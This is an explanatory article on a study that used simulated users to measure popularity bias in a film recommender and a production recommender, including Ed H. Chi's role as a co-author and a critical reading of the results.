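# Ed H. Chi and the use of simulated users to measure recommender system effects

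## What did the study set out to measure, and what was Ed Chi's part in it?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (films, videos, products) to show a user, based on that user's past interactions. After decades of study, researchers still disagree about how much these systems change what people consume. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring this by running artificial users with known behaviour through a recommender for many consecutive steps and recording what they consume. Ed H. Chi, a computer scientist at Google, is one of the paper's nine authors.

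Yao and colleagues open with the example of an app that recommends meals. Suppose that after a year, one of its users is eating a lot of dessert. The app may have pushed dessert, or it may have suggested dessert because the user kept ordering it. If the app caused the change, a different app would have led to a different diet, but if it only reflected the user's taste, the diet would have been roughly the same with another app. The question is therefore a counterfactual one about what the same user would have consumed if the recommender, or the user's reliance on it, had been different. In practice both causes probably operate at once, and Yao and colleagues ask how much each contributes to the outcome.

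The study uses food only as an example to explain the problem. The method works with any attribute of an item, including nutritional content, but the experiments track only popularity, which the authors chose because other researchers had already studied it closely. They measured whether simulated users end up with more or less widely consumed items over 50 to 150 interactions. The study has no data linking popularity to diet, politics or well-being, so conclusions about those outcomes would need other evidence.

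### Popularity bias

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour items that are already widely consumed. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) trace it to both the data and the algorithm. In MovieLens 1M, a public collection of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people, a few films hold a large share of the ratings and most have few. The algorithm can pass that skew on or make it worse by recommending popular films even to people who have no interest in them.

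Whether this counts as a fault depends on what users want. If most people like popular films, recommending them serves users well, and the "bias" is just an accurate guess. Yao and colleagues review evidence on both sides. Several studies assume that popularity is a useful signal because users do prefer popular items. Channamsetty and Ekstrand, whom they cite, found instead that a user's own liking for popular items was not reflected in the recommendations that user received, which suggests that the bias has another source. Cremonesi and colleagues found that the answer varies with the dataset. On MovieLens, removing a small number of the most popular films drastically changed how well a strategy of recommending popular films performed.

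Even for popularity bias, the best-studied bias in the field, it was an open question whether recommender systems cause the preference for blockbusters or reflect what users already like.

### Why usage logs cannot answer the question

A company that runs a recommender has records of what its users chose. Why not look there?

Two users of the food app can have order histories that look the same, each with eight desserts in ten orders, even though their tastes differ. One likes desserts and orders one whenever the app offers it. The other has no preference and picks at random, but eight in ten of the dishes the app offered were desserts.

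Logging the slates, the short lists of items the recommender shows at each step, would not be enough, though an analyst could then see which users were offered mostly dessert. The recommender built those slates from earlier orders, which came partly from taste, so people with a sweet tooth got sweeter slates. Taste therefore affects both what the app shows and what the user picks, and the log doesn't record it. An analyst who finds that users with dessert-heavy slates order more dessert has learned very little about whether the slates caused it. The log also lacks users' choices from slates the recommender never showed, which a counterfactual comparison needs.

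The problem gets worse when the company trains the next version of its model on the same log. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calls this algorithmic confounding, meaning that the algorithm learns from behaviour that its own earlier recommendations influenced.

Mansoury and colleagues consider online testing on a real platform ideal, but they used simulation because they had no platform to test on. Yao and colleagues had a production recommender and still chose artificial users, for two reasons. The experimenter sets an artificial user's tastes and so knows them, which is rarely possible with real users. Simulation also helps with unusual users. Perhaps only a few users of the food app would ever skip meals for dessert. They would barely affect the averages, and by the time enough of them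 appeared in the logs, the harm would already have happened. Researchers can run a simulated meal-skipper through the system now to see whether its recommendations would encourage the habit.

### Two kinds of feedback

A user's choices can change later recommendations in two ways that are easy to confuse. A made-up example with small numbers shows the difference.

Matrix factorization, a common design and one of the two that Yao and colleagues test, represents each film and each user as a short list of numbers. It predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose each film has two numbers, roughly how funny and how frightening it is. (In a real system, the numbers are learned in training and have no such labels.) Film A is (1, 0), film B is (0.9, 0.1), film C is (0.4, 0.9) and film D is (0, 1).

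Ana has watched only film A and liked it, so the system describes her as (1, 0). For her, B scores 0.9 and C scores 0.4, and B is at the top of her slate. She tries D, further down, and likes that too. The system updates her description to (1, 1), which raises B's score to 1.0 and C's to 1.3, so C moves above B. The system has changed its description of Ana but not the films' numbers. This is user-history feedback, in which a user's choices change what that user sees next while the model's parameters stay fixed.

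Suppose thousands of people who like comedies then choose C. Engineers retrain the model on records that include those choices, and C's row becomes (0.95, 0.9). Ben has only ever watched A. Last week B topped his slate with a score of 0.9, while C scored 0.4. This week C is on top with 0.95, even though Ben has done nothing in between. In retraining feedback like this, many users' choices become training data and change the model for everyone.

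Yao and colleagues include user-history feedback in their simulations but leave out retraining feedback. They argue that commercial systems very rarely update their parameters after every interaction, because the infrastructure is difficult, so a user takes many steps between retrainings. That seems a fair picture of one person's choices over a short period. But it leaves out the feedback loop behind a familiar worry about recommenders, that popular items become more popular because the system keeps learning from the attention its recommendations brought them.

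Mansoury and colleagues simulate that loop. In each of 20 rounds they build a model on the current ratings, generate recommendations for all users, let the users accept some of them, add the accepted items to the data and build the model again. The average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds for all three algorithms they tried. They also give a short derivation of why it should. Say the data hold N ratings with average popularity P, and the recommended items are more popular than that by a margin θ. After users accept K recommendations, the new average is

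P + Kθ / (N + K).

With a million ratings, 6,000 accepted recommendations and a margin of 10, the average rating rises by about 0.06. This rise is tiny, but the next model trains on the shifted data, so its recommendations start from a higher base. The algebra assumes, but does not prove, that recommenders keep θ positive in every round, so the rise seen in the simulation is better evidence.

With retraining turned off, Yao and colleagues mostly found that popularity jumped at the first recommendation and then slowly declined. These studies used different feedback loops, so their results seem contradictory only to a reader who treats the two kinds of feedback as the same.

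### What a test of the next recommendation misses

The standard way to evaluate a recommender is to hide some of the recorded interactions and check how well the model predicts them. Older tests hide a random portion, while newer ones hide the most recent interactions so that the model has to predict forward in time. Both kinds of test score one prediction at a time, each based on a history that a real person produced. The model's output never changes the history used for its next prediction.

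That setup cannot detect effects that build up over repeated recommendations. Suppose items are ranked by percentile from least to most consumed, and a recommender moves a user 0.3 percentile points toward the popular end with each choice. Ordinary variation between items would hide a shift that small in any single recommendation, but after 100 choices it would add up to 30 points. A one-step test can also make a temporary effect look permanent, because a recommender may lean strongly toward popular items at first and then less as it gathers information about the user.

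D'Amour and colleagues had already used simulations in other fields. They simulated bank lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention, and found that analyzing a single step did not show how such systems behave over time. Both Mansoury and colleagues and Yao and colleagues cite that work, which Yoni Halpern, second author of the recommender study, also co-authored.

Yao and colleagues therefore ask questions that only make sense over a whole trajectory, the sequence of slates, choices and ratings that builds up as a user interacts with the recommender. They ask how quickly the system encourages popular content, if it does so at all, how much the experience differs between users, and whether newcomers with almost no history fare differently from long-time users. They offer the method as a complement to accuracy testing. A recommender could do very well on next-step prediction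 and still have effects over fifty steps that nobody at the company had examined.

### From workshop talk to preprint

The study began as a workshop paper titled "Beyond Next Step Bias: Trajectory Simulation for Understanding Recommender System Behavior". It was part of the Second Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, Ethics and Society on the Web, held at The Web Conference in April 2020, which was planned for Taipei but moved online. The conference programme (The Web Conference, 2020) lists a fifteen-minute talk on the morning of 21 April. Yao and colleagues posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in January 2021 under its present title, with a note recording the old one, so some references date it to 2020 and others to 2021.

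The old title, "Beyond next step bias", is arguably the better description, because the authors followed a known bias past the first recommendation. "Measuring recommender system effects" could lead a reader to expect a study of effects on people.

Sirui Yao, the first author, lists Virginia Tech as her affiliation and states in a footnote that she completed the work while at Google. The other eight authors list Google.

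### Chi's part

Chi is seventh of the nine authors on the paper, though the workshop programme uses a different order and lists him eighth. The paper does not specify each author's contribution, so the only direct evidence of his is his place near the end of a long list, which is weak evidence.

In his curriculum vitae, Chi describes himself as Principal Scientist and Team Lead in Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, from October 2017 to April 2021, a period that covers both the workshop and the preprint. He led 70 people working on machine learning and neural recommenders, and the team's stated areas included responsible machine learning. Before that, from 2015, he led a team whose work went into YouTube. That work included recommenders built on recurrent neural networks, which process a user's history as a sequence, and changes meant to diversify the results.

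This matters for the study because the second system it tests is a large recurrent recommender used in production. Yao and colleagues never name the product, but they once call its items videos. They compare its design to several published systems, including the one in *Latent Cross* (2018), a paper by Alex Beutel, Chi and five others. Seven of the study's nine authors, including Chi, also co-wrote a 2020 paper about fairness in machine learning that Chi lists in the same CV. So the study looks like the work of an established group, some of whose members also built recommenders. That gave them access to a system outsiders could not test, but it also means that most of the auditors worked for a company whose business depends on recommenders.

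Chi has since become VP of Research at Google DeepMind, according to his website (Chi, 2025), where he now lists large language models first and recommenders further down.

Chi appears to have made no public statement about this study, or about whether recommenders cause or reflect what people consume. The nearest thing is a keynote from the same months, "Beyond Being Accurate", which he gave in February 2020 and again that August. Its abstract, in *Welcome and Keynote* from WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, opens with the engineering obstacles of noisy and sparse labels, shifting user preferences and the need to answer fast. Some of his later work does deal with long-term outcomes. His Google Research staff profile, *Ed H. Chi*, lists a 2022 paper that searched the behaviour logs of a platform with billions of users for early signs that people would visit more often over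 the following five months. That paper is about whether users come back, not what the recommender leads them to consume. The claims in the simulated-user study are therefore the joint claims of its nine authors, and nothing on record supports attributing any one of them to Chi in particular.

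## How do simulated users separate the system's effect from the user's taste?

Researchers can't tell from a usage log whether someone who mostly chose one kind of item preferred it or picked at random from recommendations dominated by it. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem by using simulated users. Each one is a programmed rule for choosing and rating items, and the rule can be written without any preference for particular items. Only the users are artificial; the recommender is a working model trained on real people's data.

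### The loop

At step t, the recommender takes the user's history so far, τₜ, and returns a slate sₜ of k items. The simulated user picks one of them, the choice cₜ, and gives it a rating rₜ. Slate, choice and rating join the history, and the recommender builds the next slate from the longer history. In symbols, with ~ marking a random draw:

sₜ = R(τₜ)

cₜ ~ C(sₜ)

rₜ ~ F(cₜ)

The slate is a function R of the history. The choice is drawn from the probabilities that the choice model C assigns to the items on the slate. The feedback model F then produces the rating from the chosen item alone.

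The history appears only in the first line, so only the recommender has a memory. The simulated user cannot get bored or acquire a taste for something halfway through, so any adaptation in the loop comes from the recommender.

Four things determine what a trajectory can look like: its length, its seed (the history the user starts with), the user's rules and the recommender. An experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed. Most of the rules involve chance, so the same settings give a different trajectory on each run, and the study analyzes many runs together.

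### How the recommender's picture of the user changes

Matrix factorization describes each film and each user with a list of numbers. The lists in the earlier example had two numbers, but in practice they are longer. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) mentions 20 to 100. Training finds the lists that best reproduce the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers to keep the model from fitting noise.

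After each rating in a simulation, the system recomputes only the user's list p, choosing the p that minimizes

Σ (p · q − r)²

where the sum runs over every film the user has rated, q is the film's list and r is the user's rating. In words, it looks for the description of the user that comes closest to explaining all of that user's ratings so far. As Koren and colleagues explain, fixing one side of the model turns the fitting into a quadratic problem with an exact solution.

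In one turn of the loop, a simulated user has rated A at +1 among the four films from before, A (1, 0), B (0.9, 0.1), C (0.4, 0.9) and D (0, 1). One rating cannot settle two numbers, so the system describes the user with the smallest list that fits, (1, 0). B scores 0.9, C scores 0.4 and D scores 0, so a slate of two holds B and C. The user picks C at random and rates it +1. The list that now gives both A and C a score of 1 is (1, 0.67), which raises D's score from 0 to 0.67. If the user had rated C at −1 instead, the list would have become (1, −1.56), and D's score would have dropped to −1.56. In a catalogue of thousands, a film with that score would never reach a slate. The study models choosing and rating separately because the same choice can lead to different recommendations depending on the rating.

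The second recommender is a recurrent neural network, which reads the history one item at a time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, give the details for a YouTube system that Yao and colleagues describe as similar to the one they tested. The network's picture of the user is a list of numbers called the state, which starts at zero. With each new item the network computes, roughly,

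new state = z × old state + i × new item

where z and i lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old picture to keep and how much of the new item to let in. (The full version also squashes both terms to keep the values small.) The weights that produce z and i are parameters, and they stay fixed while the state moves with every item.

Order therefore matters to the result. Matrix factorization produces the same list if a user's ratings are shuffled, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A recurrent network would generally end up in a different state, with older items fading. If z stayed at 0.8, about 11% of an item's contribution would remain ten items later. *Recency Dropout for Recurrent Recommender Systems* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which Chi co-wrote, measured this fading in a production system. About 6% of the recommendation probability went to items from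 the same provider as the last item consumed, but less than 2% went to the provider of an item more than 100 steps back. The influence of a simulated user's seed probably fades in a similar way.

From here, both designs multiply the user's list by each item's list and put the highest-scoring unseen items on the slate. The production system picks ten at a time from millions. It ignores explicit ratings, so the feedback model has no effect on it. It also takes timing and other circumstances as input, which simulated users don't supply, so Yao and colleagues filled in standard values, disabling part of the system. *Latent Cross* reports better recommendations from making fuller use of this kind of context.

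YouTube has since moved on from recurrent networks. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which Chi also co-wrote, describes a production model built on Google's Gemini. In the paper's scaling experiments, the input covers roughly the last 100 videos a person watched. The simulation loop would also work with this kind of model, since it only needs a model that turns a history into a slate.

### Rules for choosing and rating

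Yao and colleagues define four choice models.

| Choice model | Chance of picking an item | Top item of ten | Last item of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 1 for the top item, 0 for the others | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform | 1/k for every item | 10% | 10% |
| Ranked | proportional to 1/log(1 + rank) | about 22% | about 6% |
| α-preference | proportional to e^(αρ), where ρ is the item's popularity | varies with popularity | varies with popularity |

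For the ranked user, the weights in a slate of ten fall from 1 to 0.63, 0.5 and eventually 0.29. They add up to 4.54, so the first item has 22% of the total weight and the last has 6%. The weights here use base-2 logarithms, but the choice of base doesn't change these percentages. The rule follows earlier research on how people click through search results, where attention drops quickly at first and then more slowly.

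The lazy, uniform and ranked users choose without any information about the items themselves. The α-preference user has a taste, and α sets its strength. Suppose popularity runs from 0 to 1 and a slate holds three items at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, the user picks them about 39%, 35% and 26% of the time, a mild preference for popular items. With α = 10, the shares are about 72%, 27% and 1%. A negative α reverses the taste, so at α = −10 the least popular item gets about 94% of the picks. At α = 0, the user behaves like the uniform user.

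Yao and colleagues do not state a popularity scale for this formula, so the 0-to-1 scale here is an assumption for illustration. The scale makes a big difference because the odds between two items are e^(α × the gap in popularity). At α = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 1.1 to 1, but if the same items were at 90 and 80 on a percentile scale, the odds would be about 22,000 to 1. The study tries α from −50 to 50, and without the scale a reader can't tell how extreme the users with α closer to 0 are.

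A simulated user's preference, however strong, can only affect the choice among items on the slate. A user with a strong aversion to popular items who is shown ten very popular ones picks the least popular of the ten. The recommender then has to infer the aversion from that choice.

Simulated users follow one of two feedback models. In the positive model, the user rates every item +1. In the β-preference model, the rating depends on whether an item's popularity reaches a threshold ρ₀. With β = +1, the user rates items at or above the threshold +1 and all others −1, and with β = −1 the ratings are reversed. The threshold for the film data is 1,000, which is almost certainly a number of ratings. The data has a million ratings for 3,952 films, or about 250 per film, so a β = +1 user dislikes every film with fewer than about four times the average number of ratings.

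MovieLens users rate films from one to five stars, but the paper does not explain how it combines these ratings with ratings of +1 and −1. Presumably the authors converted the stars first. Otherwise, the model would process a simulated user's positive rating of +1 as a one-star review.

### What a user without preferences reveals

Yao and colleagues simulate a user with no preferences by combining uniform choice with positive feedback. This user is as likely to choose the least popular item on the slate as the most popular, and likes both equally. If such users still drift toward popular items on average, their preferences cannot be the cause.

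Results need to be averaged over many simulated users because a single user may pick three obscure videos in a row by chance, and the recommender will respond as if the user preferred them. Chance and the system's reaction to it can then be enough to shift that user's trajectory a long way. Over many users, these streaks should roughly cancel out in the picks themselves, so a trend that remains needs another explanation.

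Lazy and ranked users are not entirely without preferences, because they favour the top of the slate, but the recommender decides what goes there. If lazy users end up with items that are more popular than those uniform users get, the difference comes from the system's ordering together with the user's willingness to follow it. This is directly relevant to the counterfactual about a user's reliance on the recommender.

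The experimenter can then give simulated users a known preference, either by varying α while every rating stays positive or by varying β while choices stay uniform. Comparing the results with those for the blank user shows how much the recommender responds to what users pick in the first case, and to how they rate it in the second.

The seeds are a weak point in the inference. For the film recommender, each simulated user starts with a real MovieLens user's history, which reflects that person's taste. Most people in that dataset appear to rate popular films higher, so when the first recommendation is more popular than the history, the system may partly be responding to a preference already present in the seed. Yao and colleagues write that no change in popularity can be attributed to the user, which goes a bit too far for the first step. Their production experiment avoids the problem by starting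 each user with one item drawn uniformly at random, which doesn't reflect any real person's taste. They chose random seeds to see what newcomers might experience, including in unlikely cases.

Separating the system's behaviour from the current user's taste also doesn't show that the model alone is responsible for that behaviour. For instance, the supply of unseen items can change as a user works through the catalogue. The model was also trained on other people's choices, so a lean toward popular items may reflect their taste.

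### Why fixed parameters, no repeats and such simple users?

Chen and colleagues report that at YouTube, data arrived in batches every several hours and the team could not update the model online. This supports the argument that companies rarely updated their models. Fixed parameters also make simulated users easier to compare, because every user faces the same model.

Production systems have begun updating faster since then. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), Yandex Music deploys new model weights every ten minutes, and a listening event takes a median of 45 minutes to affect them. Someone who plays fifty three-minute songs would hear them from about fifteen versions of the model. In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that Instagram Reels now refreshes its representations of individual videos within about 20 seconds. Neither system retrains after every interaction,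 so what Yao and colleagues wrote about that still holds, but freezing a model for 50 to 150 steps is less realistic than it was in 2021.

Yao and colleagues' recommender also never offers an item twice. They argue that recommenders exist to help people find unfamiliar things, and that the model, having trained on a user's past items, would tend to score them too highly and keep recommending them. The rule leaves fewer items to recommend as a user goes on, which they acknowledge matters for a small catalogue like MovieLens. It suits films much better than songs. The *Sona Technical Report* treats repeated listening as normal and useful information, and Chang and colleagues allow repeats in their own simulation, citing music and shopping. The rule also wouldn't suit the food app that opens the study, since people who like a dish order it again.

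Yao and colleagues use simple simulated users because they think a realistic model of a person is at least as hard to build as a good recommender. They prefer artificial users that each test one thing, including extremes that few real people reach. Chen and colleagues had already judged realistic simulation unworkable for generating training data.

Researchers have since tried to make simulated users more realistic by prompting large language models to act as users with described personalities. This makes it harder to know what the user wants. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examined simulators in which an activity trait should affect only how long a user browses, and found that it also affected the user's preferences. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, object that most such simulators make it difficult to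 tell why the user made a given choice. By contrast, a uniform user has no preference by construction, which anyone can check in one line of the table above.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) takes a position in between, with a baseline user who draws on globally popular items, personal favourites and random unknown ones. The paper presents this as less arbitrary than pure chance. This user is more lifelike, but already leans toward popular items and so can't serve as a blank for measuring a system's effect on popularity. Another option is to estimate the choice rule from data, as in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025). That paper points out that nobody knows how well the standard rules match real behaviour, including the multinomial logit, the family to which α-preference belongs. This uncertainty matters more for predicting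 what people will do than for simulating a blank user, who isn't meant to resemble anyone.

### What the study measures

Each trajectory gives one popularity value per item consumed. For example, a user's seed item might be at the 50th popularity percentile and the next five at the 80th, 82nd, 78th, 76th and 74th.

The first-step increase is the popularity of the first item consumed minus that of the seed, here 30 points. With a real seed, Yao and colleagues instead subtract the average popularity of the whole history. A randomly drawn item is at the 50th percentile on average, but popular items by definition make up more of ordinary consumption, so the same recommendation would produce a smaller increase for an established user.

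In this example, a straight line fitted to the simulated steps has a slope of −1.8 points per step, and the end popularity, which is the value at the last step, is 74. This user's items are getting less popular, but the slope alone doesn't show that they are still 24 points above where the user started. Slopes for the two recommenders aren't directly comparable, because the production results use percentiles and the film results appear to use counts of ratings.

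An average can also obscure differences between users. If half the users had a slope of +0.4 and half −0.4, the mean would be zero, yet after 50 steps each group would have moved about 20 points, in opposite directions. So for the production system, Yao and colleagues also report the slopes at the 5th and 95th percentiles of users and the share of users whose slope is positive.

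## What did the simulations show about popularity over repeated recommendations?

In both recommenders, the first item simulated users consumed was on average more popular than the items in their histories. Over the following steps, popularity fell in the film recommender and stayed almost level in the production one. The study's design partly explains both patterns. A random seed item is less popular than what people usually consume, which makes the initial increase look larger, and a recommender that never repeats an item gradually uses up the popular ones. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) replicated two other simulations in *Simulation as Experiment*, they found that seemingly minor implementation choices often changed the outcome considerably.

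### The film recommender

Yao and colleagues trained their matrix factorization model on MovieLens 1M. They report 3,952 films, but this is probably the highest film ID, since GroupLens, the research group behind MovieLens, numbers the films from 1 to 3952. Mansoury and colleagues count 3,706 films in the same data. Each simulated user continued a real user's history for another 150 steps. Yao and colleagues present the results only in charts, which show the direction of the changes clearly but not their exact size.

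Users without preferences, who chose at random and rated everything +1, were first recommended a film clearly more popular than the average film in their history. Popularity then trended gradually downward for almost every user, and differences between users grew over time. Average popularity over the whole run was lower than at the first step, and the 150th film was less popular than that average. Yao and colleagues conclude that the recommender has a significant popularity bias that decreases over repeated recommendations.

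The size of the first step depends on which films are in the users' histories, and MovieLens influenced that. In a statement quoted in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, Joseph Konstan, one of the MovieLens founders, explains that the site's start-up procedure biased which films users rated first. For most of the site's life, it selected films by a mix of popularity and entropy (roughly, how much people's ratings of a film vary). In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) studied newer ratings, from 2015 to 2018, and found that each user's first fifteen came from a small pool of mostly well-known films. If the same is true of the older data, the films in the histories are more popular on average, which makes the first step look smaller.

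Another difference has the opposite effect. A user's history includes films they disliked, while the first slate contains only films the model predicts they will like, which for most MovieLens users tend to be popular.

Yao and colleagues then gave the simulated users preferences. Users who rated popular films +1 and all others −1 received more popular films over time than users who rated everything +1, and users with the opposite ratings received less popular ones. Preferences expressed only through choices had a smaller effect. Users who tended to pick popular films consumed more popular films overall, but popularity declined at every strength of preference, and fastest for the users who liked popular films most.

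Ratings probably had more influence than choices because of how matrix factorization works. The model already predicts that the user will like every film on a slate, so a rating of +1 mostly confirms the prediction, whichever film the user picks, while a rating of −1 contradicts it. In the earlier example with four films, changing one rating from +1 to −1 moved film D's score from 0.67 to −1.56. The real histories also reduce the effect of choices, since they average about 166 ratings and one more positive rating changes little.

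### Running out of popular films

MostPopular, one of the algorithms that Mansoury and colleagues tested, recommends the most popular films a user hasn't seen. No recommender could favour popular films more strongly. But if its popularity counts stayed fixed, a user who followed its recommendations would get a less popular film at each step, having already seen the more popular ones. A negative slope in popularity therefore doesn't show that a recommender's popularity bias is weakening.

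A small example shows how much of the film study this could explain. Suppose six films have 1,200, 600, 400, 300, 240 and 200 ratings. These counts follow a power law, in which a few films have very many ratings and most have few. Yao and colleagues report the same general shape for MovieLens. Also suppose that the recommender always shows the three most popular unseen films, whatever the user does.

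| Simulated user | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the most popular film | 1,200 | 600 | 400 | 300 |
| Picks at random (average) | 733 | 589 | 473 | 382 |
| Picks the least popular film | 400 | 300 | 240 | 200 |

This recommender doesn't respond to its users, but it reproduces the main results for their choices. The popularity of the films they choose declines for every user. The user who likes popular films consumes more of them overall but also has the steepest decline, because that user goes through the biggest hits first.

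In the actual study, an average user would have gone through about 316 films after 150 steps, counting those in their history. These make up 8.5% of the catalogue, and popular films are overrepresented among them. Some of the decline in popularity must therefore come from users running out of popular films, and the charts don't show how much is due to the recommender. Running out of films can't explain the increase at the first step, which happens before the simulation has used up any. It also can't explain the gap between users with opposite ratings, since the same rule applied to both groups.

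Yao and colleagues consider the effect negligible with a larger dataset and with popularity expressed as a percentile. The arithmetic supports this for the catalogue as a whole, since removing the 50 most popular items from a catalogue of a million lowers the highest available percentile by only 0.005 points. Percentiles also make a decline among the most popular items look much smaller. If someone watched the 150 most popular MovieLens films in order, the films' popularity would fall by only four percentile points, although the last film would have far fewer ratings than the first.

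The decline also depends on keeping the model fixed. In *Evolution of Popularity Bias*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2022) retrained a matrix factorization model during a simulation based on MovieLens 1M, and popularity bias rose quickly and then stayed high.

### The production recommender

In the second study, on the recurrent network, each simulated user started from one random item and took 50 steps. Yao and colleagues give exact results for users without preferences, and express popularity in percentiles.

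| | Uniform | Ranked | Lazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean popularity of the seed | 49.6 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Mean first-step increase | 33.5 | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| Mean slope per step | −0.028 | −0.014 | −0.099 |
| Slopes, 5th to 95th percentile of users | −0.425 to 0.443 | −0.400 to 0.478 | −0.513 to 0.394 |
| Users with a positive slope | 41.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Mean popularity at step 50 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 80.2 |

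Uniform users jumped from about the 50th percentile to the 83rd in one step and stayed near there, with an average slope equivalent to a loss of about 1.4 points over the whole run. This nearly flat slope fits the idea that much of the decline in the film study came from its small catalogue. If recommenders generally moved away from popular items as they gathered information, popularity should have clearly declined here too. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also differ in model, seeds, length and popularity scale.

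Individual users varied widely around the average. Over 40% of uniform users had a positive slope, and the top 5% had slopes above 0.44, or about 22 points over 50 steps. Yao and colleagues interpret this as high variability between users who follow the same rule. Some of the variation may be due to chance, which could produce different slopes even if every user had the same underlying trend.

A rough calculation is possible because popularity at step 50 varies between users by about 20 points, presumably a standard deviation. Suppose each item's popularity varied independently by that much around a line with a slope of −0.028. The standard error of a slope fitted to 50 items would be

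20 / √(50 × (50² − 1) / 12) ≈ 0.20

About 44% of users would then have a positive slope, and the middle 90% of slopes would run from −0.35 to 0.29. The observed range is slightly wider, and the observed share of positive slopes, 41%, is slightly lower. This is only an approximation, because successive items are probably not independent. Still, it suggests that chance could explain most of the variation in slopes, and that the 41% are not a distinct group whom the recommender steadily pushed toward popular content.

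Lazy users rely on the recommender completely, always taking the top item. Their first item was about four points more popular than a random pick from the slate. The popularity of their choices then fell by about five points over the run, ending slightly below that of the uniform users' choices. Following the system's ranking therefore made only a small difference, and it didn't last. The end values need some caution, because the paper gives exactly the same mean and spread for ranked and lazy users. The popularity of ranked users' choices barely declined and should have ended nearer the uniform users' value, so one entry may be a copying error.

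### What the first step is measured from

The increase of 33.5 points depends heavily on the seeds. Random seeds average the 50th percentile by construction, so the increase shows only that the recommender's suggestions average around the 83rd percentile. It doesn't show that the recommender would move a typical person up by 33 points.

The right comparison could even reverse the sign. Suppose a catalogue has a million videos and the second most popular gets half as many views as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The average rank of a viewed video, counting every view, is then

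1,000,000 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 69,500

Ordinary viewing in this catalogue is at around the 93rd percentile of popularity, so suggestions at the 83rd percentile would be ten points less popular. The 93 is only an illustration because the true figure for the production system isn't public, although Yao and colleagues cite research that found power laws on video sites.

Their own results point the same way once they split the uniform users by the popularity of the seed. (The fourth column adds the first-step change to the seed's popularity.)

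| Seed percentile | Mean seed | First-step change | After first step | Mean slope | At step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 13.8 | +66.1 | 79.9 | 0 | 81.9 |
| 25–50 | 37.1 | +45.9 | 83.0 | 0.008 | 82.4 |
| 50–75 | 62.5 | +20.1 | 82.6 | −0.007 | 82.9 |
| 75–100 | 88.4 | −1.53 | 86.9 | −0.067 | 84.0 |

Simulated users who started with popular items, as most real viewers probably do, saw no increase in popularity on average. The change at the first recommendation ranged from a 66-point rise to a 1.5-point fall across the groups, but the recommended items were about equally popular. The lowest and highest groups started 75 points apart. The gap was 7 points after one recommendation and about 2 after fifty.

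For a newcomer whose only recorded interaction is with an obscure video, though, the large jump is real.

### Users who strongly prefer or avoid popular items

Yao and colleagues also simulated users whose choices depended on popularity. At α = 50, the strongest preference for popular items, users quickly reached the most popular items in the catalogue, wherever they started. At α = −50, users seemed to be moving toward moderately popular items, but after 20 steps their trajectories still differed significantly depending on the seed.

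After the first step, popularity moved against users' preferences. It jumped very sharply at first and then drifted down for users who liked popular items, while for those who avoided them it rose slightly at first and then kept rising. By step 50, the two groups were closer together than after the first step, although clear differences remained. This may look as if the recommender pulled everyone back toward the middle.

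Simpler explanations are possible. Users near the 100th percentile have little room to move except down. The whole pattern can also arise because the items users don't pick stay on the slate, even if the recommender never adapts to their choices. Suppose it ranks seven videos in a fixed order, with popularity percentiles of 80, 95, 60, 85, 75, 90 and 70, and shows the first three that the user hasn't watched. A user who always picks the most popular video on the slate gets 95, 85, 80, 90 and 75. A user who always picks the least popular gets 60, 80, 75, 85 and 70. The popularity of the first user's picks trends down and that of the second's trends up, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 5.

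This happens because each user takes the videos that suit them best and leaves the rest. The user who avoids popular videos soon has a slate full of popular ones they have already passed over, so almost any new video is the least popular one available. Unlike the shortage of popular films, this effect doesn't disappear in a large catalogue. It depends on how many items stay on the slate from one step to the next, which Yao and colleagues don't report. The production network updates its representation of the user after every item, so its slates presumably change more than in the example, which would weaken the effect.

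### Reacting to noise, or assuming popular items?

Users who choose at random end up between the 80th and 85th percentiles of popularity. Yao and colleagues suggest that this happens because, in some cases, the model either responds strongly to pure noise or disregards the starting item and defaults to a fairly popular item as a good guess.

The lazy users' results give little support to the noise explanation. These users make no random choices, so once the seed is fixed, the recommender determines the rest of the trajectory. Their slopes are spread slightly more widely than those of uniform users, but should be more similar if reactions to random picks were driving trajectories apart. The random seed could still matter, but differences in seed popularity mostly vanish after one step.

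That rapid convergence fits the second explanation better. But the model must use the seed to some extent, because the seed still made a difference after 20 steps for users who avoided popular items. The study also tracks only popularity, so it can't distinguish a model that recommends the same hits to everyone from one that matches the seed's subject but not its popularity, for example by following an obscure cooking video with well-known cooking videos.

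Predicting that a newcomer will want something popular may also be sensible. The network learns to predict which item a real person will consume next, with extra weight on satisfying items. If most people who watch one obscure video then watch something better known, a popular video is a good prediction for them. Yao and colleagues ask whether popular content is a reasonable assumption for users with minimal and noisy preferences, but leave the question open.

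## How far can results from simulated users be trusted?

There is little reason to doubt that the slates Yao and colleagues recorded show what the tested recommenders recommended, but it is less certain that they show how recommenders affect people.

### What would the person have watched anyway?

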